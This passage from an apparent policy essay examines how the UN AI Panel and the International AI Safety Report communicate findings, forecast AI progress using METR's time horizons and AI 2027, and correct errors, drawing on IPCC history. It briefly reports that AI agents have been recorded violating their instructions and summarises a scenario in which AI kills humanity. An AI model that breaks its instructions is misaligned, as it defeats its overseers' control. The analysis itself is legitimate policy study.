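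Later experiments on party politics found larger losses of trust. In *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang (2023) told some of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Donald Trump's supporters who were told this trusted the journal much less and requested its articles on vaccines much less often when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden's supporters hardly changed their view of the journal.

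Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg found a similar pattern for individual academics in *Politicized Scientists* (2024). They asked several thousand Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics with different political posts on Twitter. Respondents rated neutral academics as the most credible. Academics with stronger political posts lost more credibility, especially among people with opposing politics.

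Yet when Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed almost 72,000 people for *Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society Across 68 Countries* (2025), a majority wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking. Respondents were presumably not thinking of scientists who argue for policies that the respondents themselves strongly opposed.

None of these experiments tested the head of an official assessment. The scientist in Kotcher's experiment held no office and wrote a single post, whereas a chair may campaign for years, and listeners may remember the chair's title better than the argument. Zhang's study comes closer because *Nature* is an institution, but endorsing a presidential candidate is far more partisan than asking for rules on AI. All three experiments also measured Americans' reactions, mostly those of members of the public, while an assessment's main readers are officials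 in many countries.

The Council's statement that advocacy "can only hurt" credibility is too strong as a claim about scientists in general. It is still sensible advice for the head of an official body, because advocacy seems to reduce credibility mostly among people who already disagree. For an AI assessment, that group includes the governments most inclined to ignore it.

### Bengio's several roles

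Besides leading both assessments, Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, which does AI safety research. In September 2025 he backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for governments to agree on limits AI must never cross. When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether AI was a weapon of mass destruction, he replied, "Not now, but it could become," according to Business Today (2026). The outlet also reported that he wanted red lines like those for nuclear weapons.

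Maria Ressa backed the same appeal, so both of the UN Panel's co-chairs have publicly supported a policy on a subject the Panel assesses. They did so before joining it, and Bengio told reporters in July that both were still active in policy discussions outside the UN.

This arrangement can cause problems even if everyone involved is honest. Evidence on the largest AI risks is thin, so the assessment relies heavily on judgement, for example about how much space to give researchers who doubt that loss of control is likely. Bengio picks the AI Safety Report's writers, and LawZero exists because he considers present methods of making AI safe inadequate. He would find it awkward to preside over an assessment that found them adequate. Because he leads both bodies, anyone who distrusts him has a reason to dismiss both reports, and US officials hostile to international AI governance are already inclined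 to do so.

The case for letting Bengio speak is that governments need to hear from people who understand a danger well. An AFP reporter made this argument to the co-chairs in July, saying that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science, that this hadn't worked, and that many of its experts had since joined the fight against climate change. A ban on campaigners would also favour candidates who keep their opinions to themselves, and readers can allow for a known opinion more easily than a hidden one. Bengio also doesn't talk only of disaster. In September, after former employees of AI companies had warned of human extinction, he distinguished what scientists know from what they can only extrapolate, which experts disagree about. According to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), he added that shouting about the danger has a drawback, because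 opponents can shout just as loudly.

Both arguments have merit, but one applies to ordinary members and the other to chairs. If ordinary members had to keep quiet, the public would lose 38 well-informed voices on the UN Panel alone, with little benefit, because few people mistake one member's opinion for the Panel's. Only the chairs can present the findings as the Panel's own, whereas plenty of other scientists can argue for red lines. While they hold the post, chairs should be free to describe how serious a risk is but should not endorse a specific policy that their next report will have to assess. Someone who finds that too restrictive can contribute as an author instead. The AI Safety Report might lose Bengio as chair this way, which would hurt it, because his name has probably attracted both authors and readers.

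### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Other critics think Bengio's influence does harm by drawing attention to future catastrophe and away from what companies are doing now. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) bases this criticism on the Panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The Panel leaves out objectives altogether and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this wording reflects Bengio's concern with existential risk and argues that it hides the people who design the systems. He adds that warnings about existential risk give the industry free advertising by making its products sound immensely powerful.

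Salvaggio is right that the definition no longer mentions people, and the Panel could easily add them back. But he doesn't show that Bengio removed them. The OECD had cut "human-defined" three years earlier, and textbooks have long described AI in terms of perceiving and acting. Forty people signed the report, so we would need the drafts to know who wanted which words. Salvaggio himself notes that the Panel calls decisions about design and deployment the main drivers of harm.

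The executive summary doesn't support the complaint that future risks crowd out present harms either. Its passage on risks begins with about 130 words on harms that are already happening, including child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users. About 145 words cover what may come next, and another 40 cover the concentration of wealth and power. Even the paragraph on the future includes fraud and disinformation.

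Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the wider worry that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present problems in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Their three experiments, with 10,800 participants, used headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. The study measured only public worry. One subject could still displace another in a ministry where four officials work on AI and have limited time to read, or in a limited research budget.

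The critics have better evidence in the press release for the July launch than in the report. Neither co-chair's statement in the release mentions deepfakes, abuse material or chatbots. Bengio's statement is about "catastrophic harm" and Ressa's includes risks to "our species", although she spoke at length about disinformation at the briefing that day.

### One finding on launch day

The table traces one finding from the report through to the Secretary-General's call to governments. It draws on the briefing, the United Nations press release (2026), and Guterres's prepared text (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

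| Where | Wording | What changed | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, executive summary | "No scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and growing evidence that some do | | Description |
| Bengio at the briefing | "No known technical guarantees that AI will follow our instructions, norms, or laws" | Agents become AI in general; norms and laws are new | Description |
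| Ressa at the briefing | "Control is not guaranteed" | No mention of agents or instructions | Description, as a headline |
| Bengio in the press release | Science "cannot guarantee" that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" | A broken instruction becomes a catastrophe | Description, with much more alarm |
| Ressa in the press release | The risks "are too high" | Adds a view on how much risk is acceptable | Value judgement |
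| Guterres at the briefing | "Do not wait" | Tells governments what to do | Recommendation |

Bengio's sentence in the press release is defensible, since the Panel also writes in the report that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But it is less informative than the report's original sentence, which refers to something people have observed AI agents doing. For many powerful technologies, scientists cannot guarantee that there will be no catastrophe.

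Ressa went beyond description when she called the risk "too high". Researchers can estimate a risk, but whether it is too high depends on what people are willing to accept in return for the benefits. She may well be right, but it is a problem that she made this judgement as co-chair, in a press release announcing the Panel's findings.

Guterres holds a political office, so he was entitled to make his recommendation, and he then left the podium out of respect for the Panel's independence. The press release separated him from the Panel less clearly, because it printed his appeal to leaders to act "without delay" directly below the co-chairs' statements. Within days, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, by a UN writer (Kawamori, 2026), wrongly credited Ressa with the words "the cost of waiting is rising", which the press release attributes to Guterres.

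The co-chairs also published a joint message that day, which said the race for advantage was leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". The press release calls the message personal, but the Panel hosts it on the same web page as the report. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes the message at the top of its story, then reports that the Panel "calls for" more investment in data sets for diverse languages.

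Careful wording does not always prevent an assessment from being mistaken for advocacy. A photo caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) stated that the AI Safety Report had "pushed for tighter regulations", although that report makes no recommendations. Journalists expect a report on a danger to make recommendations, so an assessment has to state repeatedly that it makes none.

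### Who speaks, in what capacity and from what text

These rules would have prevented most of the problems at the July launch:

1. The assessment's press release contains only findings. The Secretary-General, or the host government, publishes any call to action separately and under its own name.
2. Every statement about a finding, including quotations from the chairs, carries the page number of the sentence behind it. An author of that chapter checks that the wording is no stronger.
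3. At official events, chairs speak only as chairs. Nobody switches to a personal capacity halfway through an answer, as Pachauri did in 2009 and Ressa did in July, when she told a reporter she was "speaking not as a panel chair".
4. At other events, members may say what they like in their own names. They ask the organisers to introduce them by their ordinary job, and they leave the assessment's name and logo off their slides.
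5. Chairs do not endorse specific policies that the next report will assess. The assessment lists the positions they took before their appointment beside their declarations of interests.
6. At least four people are trained to speak for the assessment, and each takes questions on their own field. On the UN Panel, Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, could answer questions about child safety.

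Spokespeople also need a better answer when asked what governments should do. Al Jazeera's correspondent asked in July why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the Panel's role, and Ressa admitted that this might sound like a cop-out. They could have answered from the report that developers largely design their own safety tests, and that AI has no equivalent of the independent assessment that medicines and aircraft go through. Governments that want assurances that don't depend on the developer's goodwill would need similar assessment for AI, and it is for them to decide whether an international body should carry it out.

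Ressa had a fair objection to this kind of restraint. She told reporters that careful, hedged warnings are drowned out by louder messages. But on launch day the Secretary-General of the United Nations could give the forceful warning on the Panel's behalf. So the Panel could have stated in its own press release that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that researchers have recorded cases where they did not.

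## Writing forecasts and dated claims

Anyone can use the recorded cases to check the statement that AI agents have broken their instructions, but readers have to wait until a forecast's date to check it. By then, an annual assessment may have published several more forecasts. Governments still want forecasts because they have to plan. The IPCC's best-known mistake was a forecast, and much of the damage came from its wording.

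### Why "2035" hurt more than a vague exaggeration

People remember the 2007 report's claim about Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 because it contained a year, which fits into a headline and which a specialist can test. In a letter to *Science* in January 2010, Graham Cogley and colleagues calculated that the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times as fast as between 1960 and 1999 to disappear by then. Hardly anyone remembers the statements in the same report that Shapiro's committee found too vague to refute. If the chapter had said only that the glaciers could shrink dramatically within decades, the source would have been just as poor, but critics could not have tested the claim with a calculation.

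The chapter also called the likelihood "very high". In the IPCC's 2007 vocabulary, "very high confidence" meant at least nine chances in ten of being right. The mistake cast doubt on the IPCC's whole system for expressing certainty, because readers couldn't tell which other strong terms rested on a campaign group's report. The forecast was conditional on continued warming, but the date was wrong even if the warming continued.

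*New priorities for climate science and climate economics in the 2020s* raises the same worry about climate models. If a projection is too narrow and proves wrong, or if the next generation of models gives a very different one, people may doubt climate science in general. This argument is plausible and fits what happened in 2010, but the effect has not been measured.

Leaving out dates altogether would be safer for assessors, but ministers can't plan with a vague forecast, and nobody can learn from how it turned out.

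### Understatement gets less attention

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013) that climate scientists lean towards caution. They reviewed comparisons of earlier projections with what later happened, and found that the IPCC's physical science reports had underestimated several important changes and overestimated fewer. They suggested that scientists' habits of restraint and scepticism make them demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a mild one.

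The IPCC's sea level projections show how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any rapid acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which models could not yet represent. It disclosed this, but the range still looked complete. In 2013, when it included some of that ice, its range for roughly the same period was 26 to 82 centimetres.

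Authors have a reason to prefer understating a risk, because an exaggerated forecast can cause a scandal, while an understated one usually leads to a journal article some years later. *Grand (meta) challenges in planetary health* cites the climate scientist James Hansen's suggestion that "scientific reticence" delayed public recognition of the risk.

The argument is easy to abuse, though, because it can justify any higher number. *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* predicts that warming of 2°C will cause about a billion premature deaths, and cites the IPCC's conservatism as a reason the figure may be too low. An assessor who suspects understatement should look for the missing process, like the ice flow, rather than just raise the estimate.

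AI has several times progressed faster than experts expected. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported a survey on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Experts gave even odds that AI would score 75 per cent on its undergraduate-level problems by 2030. Five months later, the Panel reported a best score of 88 per cent on FrontierMath. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but the experts' forecast was almost certainly years too late.

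Individual forecasters have had the same experience. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's central guess was that AI would be able to complete 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year. In March, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Experts sometimes overestimate AI progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents to one survey expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025. The best model reached 81 per cent. The same respondents predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. An assessment therefore cannot apply one general correction to expert opinion, and has to check the forecasting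 record for each measure.

### How the two AI assessments write about the future

Bengio and colleagues mostly write their forecasts as conditional sentences. They write that if capabilities keep improving at the current rate, AI systems will by 2030 complete well-defined software tasks that would take an engineer several days. They explain that the projection assumes an 80 per cent success rate, which is probably too low for many professional uses, and that the test tasks are tidier than real work. This careful wording lets a reader see exactly what the forecast depends on.

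"By 2030" is ambiguous because it could mean the start or the end of that year. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 3.3 over those 12 months.

Using the six-year average doubling time of seven months also makes the projection rather conservative. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which came out five days before the AI Safety Report, put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period but only 131 days since 2023. The writers could hardly have included a figure that new, but the difference is large. Starting from 30-minute tasks, two years of growth leads to tasks of about six and a half hours at the slower rate and 24 hours at the faster one.

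The AI Safety Report also includes four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed. AI progress stalls in the first, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, and slows, continues or accelerates in the others. In the last, AI matches people at most cognitive work done on a computer. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and report little agreement among experts on which is most likely. A ministry can use the scenarios to test whether a policy would work in each, but they are nearly worthless as a forecast because almost any outcome would fit one of them.

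The report is more informative where it gives probabilities and their sources. Researchers asked two groups how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20 per cent, and generalists with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. Governments can see from these figures that both groups think such rapid progress is unlikely but not negligible, and that the specialists think it more likely than the generalists do.

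In its executive summary, the UN Panel bases its main forecast on a study in which the length of software tasks that the best systems can complete doubled "every four to seven months". If that pace holds, the Panel expects agents to "soon" handle jobs that take programmers days or weeks. The Panel included the faster recent rate and made its forecast conditional, but it gave no date, success rate or starting point. The range "four to seven" likely combines two trends, the long-run one and the faster one since 2023, though a reader would probably take it for the margin of error of a single estimate.

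### Rewriting the doubling sentence

The figures come from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

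horizon(*p*) = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is the horizon at 50 per cent, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80 per cent, the term in brackets is a quarter, so the horizon is shorter. The AI Safety Report gives about 2.5 hours at 50 per cent for 2025 but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80 per cent. A sentence that omits the success rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of five or more. The report adds that a model with a 2.5-hour horizon succeeds less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. On METR's curve, the report's other figures imply a success rate of about 40 per cent on those tasks.

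METR's tasks are self-contained, with results that a computer can score, and the people it times are new to them, like a freelancer on the first day. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI system can work alone for 12 hours. METR also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

Over 24 months, a four-month doubling time gives six doublings, or 64-fold growth, while a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 doublings, or about 11-fold growth. These results differ by a factor of six, and the starting point is even less certain. Cotra reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as about 12 hours at 50 per cent success, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table applies both growth rates to the estimate and both ends of its interval, then converts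 the results into eight-hour working days.

| Horizon in February 2026 | February 2028, doubling every seven months | February 2028, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (low end) | 57 hours, or 7 days | 339 hours, or 42 days |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 129 hours, or 16 days | 768 hours, or 96 days |
| 66 hours (high end) | 711 hours, or 89 days | 4,224 hours, or 528 days |

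The corners are unlikely because each combines two extremes, but the range for early 2028 still runs from about a week of work to more than two years. Growth could also exceed 64 times. The interval around METR's doubling time since 2023 goes down to 107 days, which would mean growth of more than 110 times in two years.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, that bias might affect the doubling time too, but the blogger could not test for it. In an assessment, a projection of how many times longer the tasks will get is therefore more reliable than a promise of "days or weeks".

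Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising time horizons from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to be wary of extrapolating from the older part of the trend.

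In May 2026 METR warned that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. It published a further update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

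With the evidence it had in July, the UN Panel could have written:

> METR measures the length of self-contained software tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. The length of task that the best AI systems complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2023. If growth continues at a rate between these two, this length will grow by a factor of 11 to 64 between July 2026 and July 2028, but growth could also slow down or speed up. The tests do not cover work that is open-ended or depends on knowing a particular organisation. We will compare this projection with new measurements in each annual report.

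This version remains accurate whether growth is 11 times or 64 times. If progress stalls, the condition fails, and the Panel can report that without having misled anyone. But a purely conditional statement can never be wrong, so the Panel should also state how likely its members think growth is to stay within the range. If they can't agree, it can publish the spread of their answers.

### AI 2027 and its changing dates

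The best-known dated forecast about AI came from outside the official bodies. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and during 2027 its systems overtake people at every task. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it keeps racing and AI kills everyone by the middle of 2030.

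*AI 2027* drew attention because it was specific. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. Bengio recommended it in a quotation on its website, while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. The year is in the title, but the caveat that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower is in a side box.

The year 2027 was also easy to misunderstand, because it was the authors' most likely single year, not their median, the date by which they thought the forecast event had a 50 per cent chance of happening. The median is later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively.

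Newspapers treated this as a retreat. The *Guardian* announced that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The *Irish Examiner*'s *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the date for AI writing code autonomously had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that journalists had compared its old most likely year with a new median. Lifland's median for a similar coding milestone had moved only from 2030 to early 2032. The group also admitted that it had not shown its old medians very prominently.

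Sympathetic readers exaggerated in the other direction. *Checking in on AI-2027* declared the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and put progress about a month behind the scenario. The forecasters' own assessment was harsher. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The forecasters also acknowledged an error in a graph they had circulated. METR's coding measure was moving at 0.66 times the speed predicted in that graph, but was slightly ahead of what their model actually implied.

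AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), progress was at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The group also conceded that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. It now states that its dates are based on AI progressing as fast as is technically possible.

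Several of the scenario's predictions for 2026 can now be compared with events:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI makes software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Newsroom America cites a METR study from November suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American company's in mid-2026 | About four months behind on one combined benchmark by August, though the forecasters suspect that the true gap was larger |
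| China merges its AI research into one state-backed effort from mid-2026 | No sign of it by August, according to the forecasters |
| AI completes coding tasks of about three working weeks at 80 per cent success by the end of 2026 | METR's tasks in May could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, even at 50 per cent |

The forecasters did well on coding and on AI's contribution to research, but their predicted dates were somewhat early overall and they misjudged Chinese politics. Research judgement is harder to score. METR's staff rejected every test that AI designed. However, the August update cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing research directions on tasks with checkable answers.

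Readers can see that "2027" was neither refuted nor vindicated only because the group published numbers, graded them and kept its old forecasts online. An official assessment should copy those habits but leave scenario stories to others. A non-profit can change its dates three times in a year and lose little except some goodwill. If the UN had published the same story, every revision would have made headlines about the UN. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. An official body that published forecasts and also proposed such a policy would invite the charge that it had chosen the forecasts to suit the policy.

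### A procedure for dated claims

Before a statement about the future goes into an assessment, its author should be able to complete these steps:

1. **Condition.** Write down what has to continue or happen for the forecast to hold, and what would show that it no longer does.
2. **Range.** Give both ends and explain where they come from, such as a statistical interval, two periods of data or two groups of experts.
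3. **Measure.** Name the test, the success rate and the starting value. Check that the test will still work on the forecast's date. METR's suite ran out of long tasks well before the end of 2026.
4. **Probability.** Use a number, or a term with a published numerical meaning. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows what happens otherwise. Anthropic's "we expect" sounds like a probability above 50 per cent, while some of its other statements sound weaker, so nobody can say how wrong the company will be if the date passes.
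5. **Source.** Cite whoever made the estimate first, with the version and date.
6. **Review.** Set a date for checking the forecast, name the person responsible, and write down in advance what result would count as a miss.

Scenarios need a separate chapter, with no confidence terms and no year in the title. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the AI 2027 group forced itself to choose one set of goals for its fictional AI, although it gave that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. A reader who finds such a detail next to the report's findings may mistake it for a finding.

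Policy can also make a scenario look wrong. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* describes how, in 2020, Imperial College London projected millions of deaths from COVID-19 if people did not keep their distance. Governments acted, so the projection no longer matched events. An AI assessment that projects a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks will need to include the words "if defences stay as they are", in case companies then improve their defences.

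Finally, the assessment should publish a record of its past forecasts, including the ones that went well. Neither AI body would need long to start one:

| Forecast | Published | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds that AI scores 75 per cent on FrontierMath by 2030 (expert survey in the AI Safety Report) | February 2026 | Too slow, if the problems match: the UN Panel reported 88 per cent in July |
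| AI completes software tasks lasting hours by 2027–2028, at 80 per cent success, if the seven-month doubling continues (AI Safety Report) | February 2026 | Open, but the trend since 2023 is faster than the one assumed |
| Progress by 2030 could stall, slow, continue or accelerate (AI Safety Report) | February 2026 | Nobody can score it, because it has no probabilities |
| AI agents "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, if the trend continues (UN Panel) | July 2026 | Nobody can score it, because it has no date or success rate |

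Assessors who keep a record of their forecasts and their outcomes can show how often their past ranges held, which answers charges of alarmism much better than a statement of principle does. The record also gives hostile readers a list of misses, but they will compile one anyway and leave out the successes.

### When policymakers want a single number

Officials may object that they can't budget for a range, because a ministry has to hire a specific number of people and build a sea wall to a specific height. If the assessment doesn't supply a single number, someone less careful will. Newsroom America, for instance, wrote that METR's original plot showed task length doubling every four months. The original doubling time was about seven months, and four months is the later, faster rate.

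Forecasting a single number creates its own problems. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* recounts how a scientific report for North Carolina projected that the sea would rise 39 inches by 2100, with a range from 15 to 55. Local groups worried about the economic cost campaigned effectively against policies that might follow. The paper attributes their success to the projection's excessive precision. That is only part of the explanation, because people who stood to lose money would probably have fought a range as well. But a precise figure for a date nearly a century away was easy to attack, even with the range beside it.

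Somebody has to choose a number, as the objection says, but the right choice depends on the consequences of a mistake, which differ between ministries. Suppose a government agency is commissioning tests that should remain difficult for AI for two years. If it plans for an 11-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete, but that length doubles every four months, AI will catch up with the tests after about 14 months, and the agency will have no reliable measurements for the other ten. If it plans for 64-fold growth and growth is only 11-fold, it will have paid for some very long tasks that no system can complete yet, which it can use later. The agency should therefore plan for 64. A ministry deciding whether to replace its programmers with AI agents faces the opposite risk and should plan for 11 or less.

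An assessment can make this easier by publishing both ends of the range with an example of a decision that suits each. If its experts agree on a central estimate, it should print that in the same sentence as the range. It should not use the midpoint of the range as a central estimate. The geometric midpoint of 11 and 64 is about 26, and no study or group of experts has predicted that.

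## Correcting errors and answering in public

Some mistakes will get past every check on sources, review and wording, so an assessment needs a procedure for correcting them after publication. The IPCC had none when critics attacked its date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, so its leaders had to improvise, and they took ten weeks to admit the error. The IPCC did not adopt a procedure until May 2011.

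### Ten weeks from challenge to admission

In November 2009, India's environment ministry published a review of glacier research by Vijay Raina, a former deputy head of the Geological Survey of India, who disputed the IPCC's claim. DNA, an Indian newspaper, reported that the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the review as "unscientific". *Pachauri Slams India's Glaciers Report* (Randeep Ramesh, 2009) says that by 10 November he had also accused the ministry of arrogance. *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), an article by a group of climate scientists on RealClimate, notes that John Nielsen-Gammon set out the error in a blog post in December 2009.

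The IPCC continued to defend its claim about the glaciers. On 9 January 2010, Oneindia (2010) relayed a *New Scientist* report in which Pachauri called Raina's work "voodoo science" that lacked peer review. Murari Lal, the chapter's lead author, "outright rejected" the idea that the IPCC was wrong. The following week, *New Scientist* traced the claim to a 1999 interview with a scientist. On 19 January, *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim* (Vaughan, 2010) reported that the IPCC had begun to review the passage. The IPCC's leaders published a statement the next day.

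Pachauri may have had good reasons to doubt Raina's wider claim that there was no evidence of climate change shrinking the glaciers, but he could have checked the date without accepting that claim. It would have taken an afternoon at most to look up the chapter's reference and find that it was a campaign group's report, which had not been peer-reviewed either.

In the IPCC (2010) statement of 20 January, the chair, vice-chairs and working group co-chairs conceded that one paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" of how fast the glaciers were retreating and when they would disappear. They also regretted the "poor application" of IPCC procedures. Press reports such as Doyle (2010), *Himalayan glacier melt overstated*, described this as regret for exaggerating the melting, which is more than the leaders had written.

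The statement was a poor correction. Its first paragraph is a long quotation from another volume of the assessment, which the leaders then call "robust". They never mention the year 2035 or replace the faulty sentence, which readers had to get from journalists such as Raloff, in *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*. The leaders write that the problem "recently" came to their attention, but don't name Raina or anyone else who had raised it. The most useful part is a footnote in which they identify the exact paragraph and say that the report's Technical Summary repeats some of it.

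The delay did further damage. Raina told The Hindu (2010) that the statement did not satisfy him and that he wanted a personal apology from Pachauri. Pachauri apologised, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief, but John Sauven of Greenpeace and the journalist George Monbiot, who both accepted the science of climate change, called for his resignation.

India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, announced a national network to assess climate change and a new institute for Himalayan glaciology. Governance Now's *Pachauri a climate evangelist, says Jairam* quotes him as saying that India "cannot depend only on IPCC" and reports signs that his ministry would stop funding the IPCC. The IPCC's delay was only one cause. Outlook India's *Frost Bites* reports that Ramesh and Pachauri had already fallen out over India's position before the Copenhagen summit, and India might have wanted its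 own network anyway. But Pachauri's "voodoo science" remark made the quarrel worse and insulted a member government that was right about the date.

### The Dutch sea-level figure: an error from a trusted source

In its chapter on Europe, the same 2007 report also said that 55 per cent of the Netherlands was below sea level. On 5 February 2010, just over two weeks after the statement, the Dutch government asked the IPCC for an explanation because the government's own figure was 26 per cent, according to *Netherlands adds to UN climate report controversy* (2010).

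This time the incorrect text came from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), a government body well placed to know the correct figure. The text said that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lies below sea level. PBL's *Correction wording flood risks for the Netherlands in IPCC report* explains that 55 per cent of the country is at risk of flooding, with 26 per cent below sea level and another 29 per cent at risk of flooding from rivers.

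Other official bodies had made similar mistakes. In its reply, the IPCC pointed to a Dutch transport ministry report that put "about 60%" of the country below sea level, according to DutchNews' *UN climate panel admits Dutch sea level error* (2010). An author who checked the figure against a second source might therefore have found one that seemed to confirm it.

A check on definitions could have prevented this error, but a stricter rule on grey literature would not have, since a national agency is the obvious source on a country's geography. For each number in a summary, someone should write down what the source counted and out of what total. For the Dutch figure, the answer would have been "land at risk of flooding", which does not match the printed sentence. Many figures in AI assessments are vulnerable to the same error, such as the share of a company's code that AI "generates".

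PBL's correction is much better than the IPCC's statement on the glaciers. In two short paragraphs, the agency gives the page number, quotes the error, gives the correct figures and admits that it wrote the text. It adds that the conclusion about flood risk still holds.

The two errors worried the Dutch parliament, so the environment minister ordered PBL, which had supplied one of the errors, to search for others. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the work.

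### The IPCC's 2011 error protocol

The co-chairs of Working Group II, whose report contained both errors, drafted a procedure in 2010. The IPCC adopted a revised version in Abu Dhabi in May 2011 and amended it in 2013. For an alleged error in a chapter, the IPCC (2011) protocol works like this:

1. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat by email. The IPCC's *Error Protocol* page asks for the sender's name, organisation and country, and for the chapter, page and line.
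2. The secretariat logs the claim, acknowledges it and forwards it to the working group's current co-chairs.
3. The co-chairs and the working group's bureau decide whether to act. If they all agree that the claim needs no action, the secretariat tells the sender and closes the case. Otherwise the co-chairs consult the chapter's coordinating lead authors.
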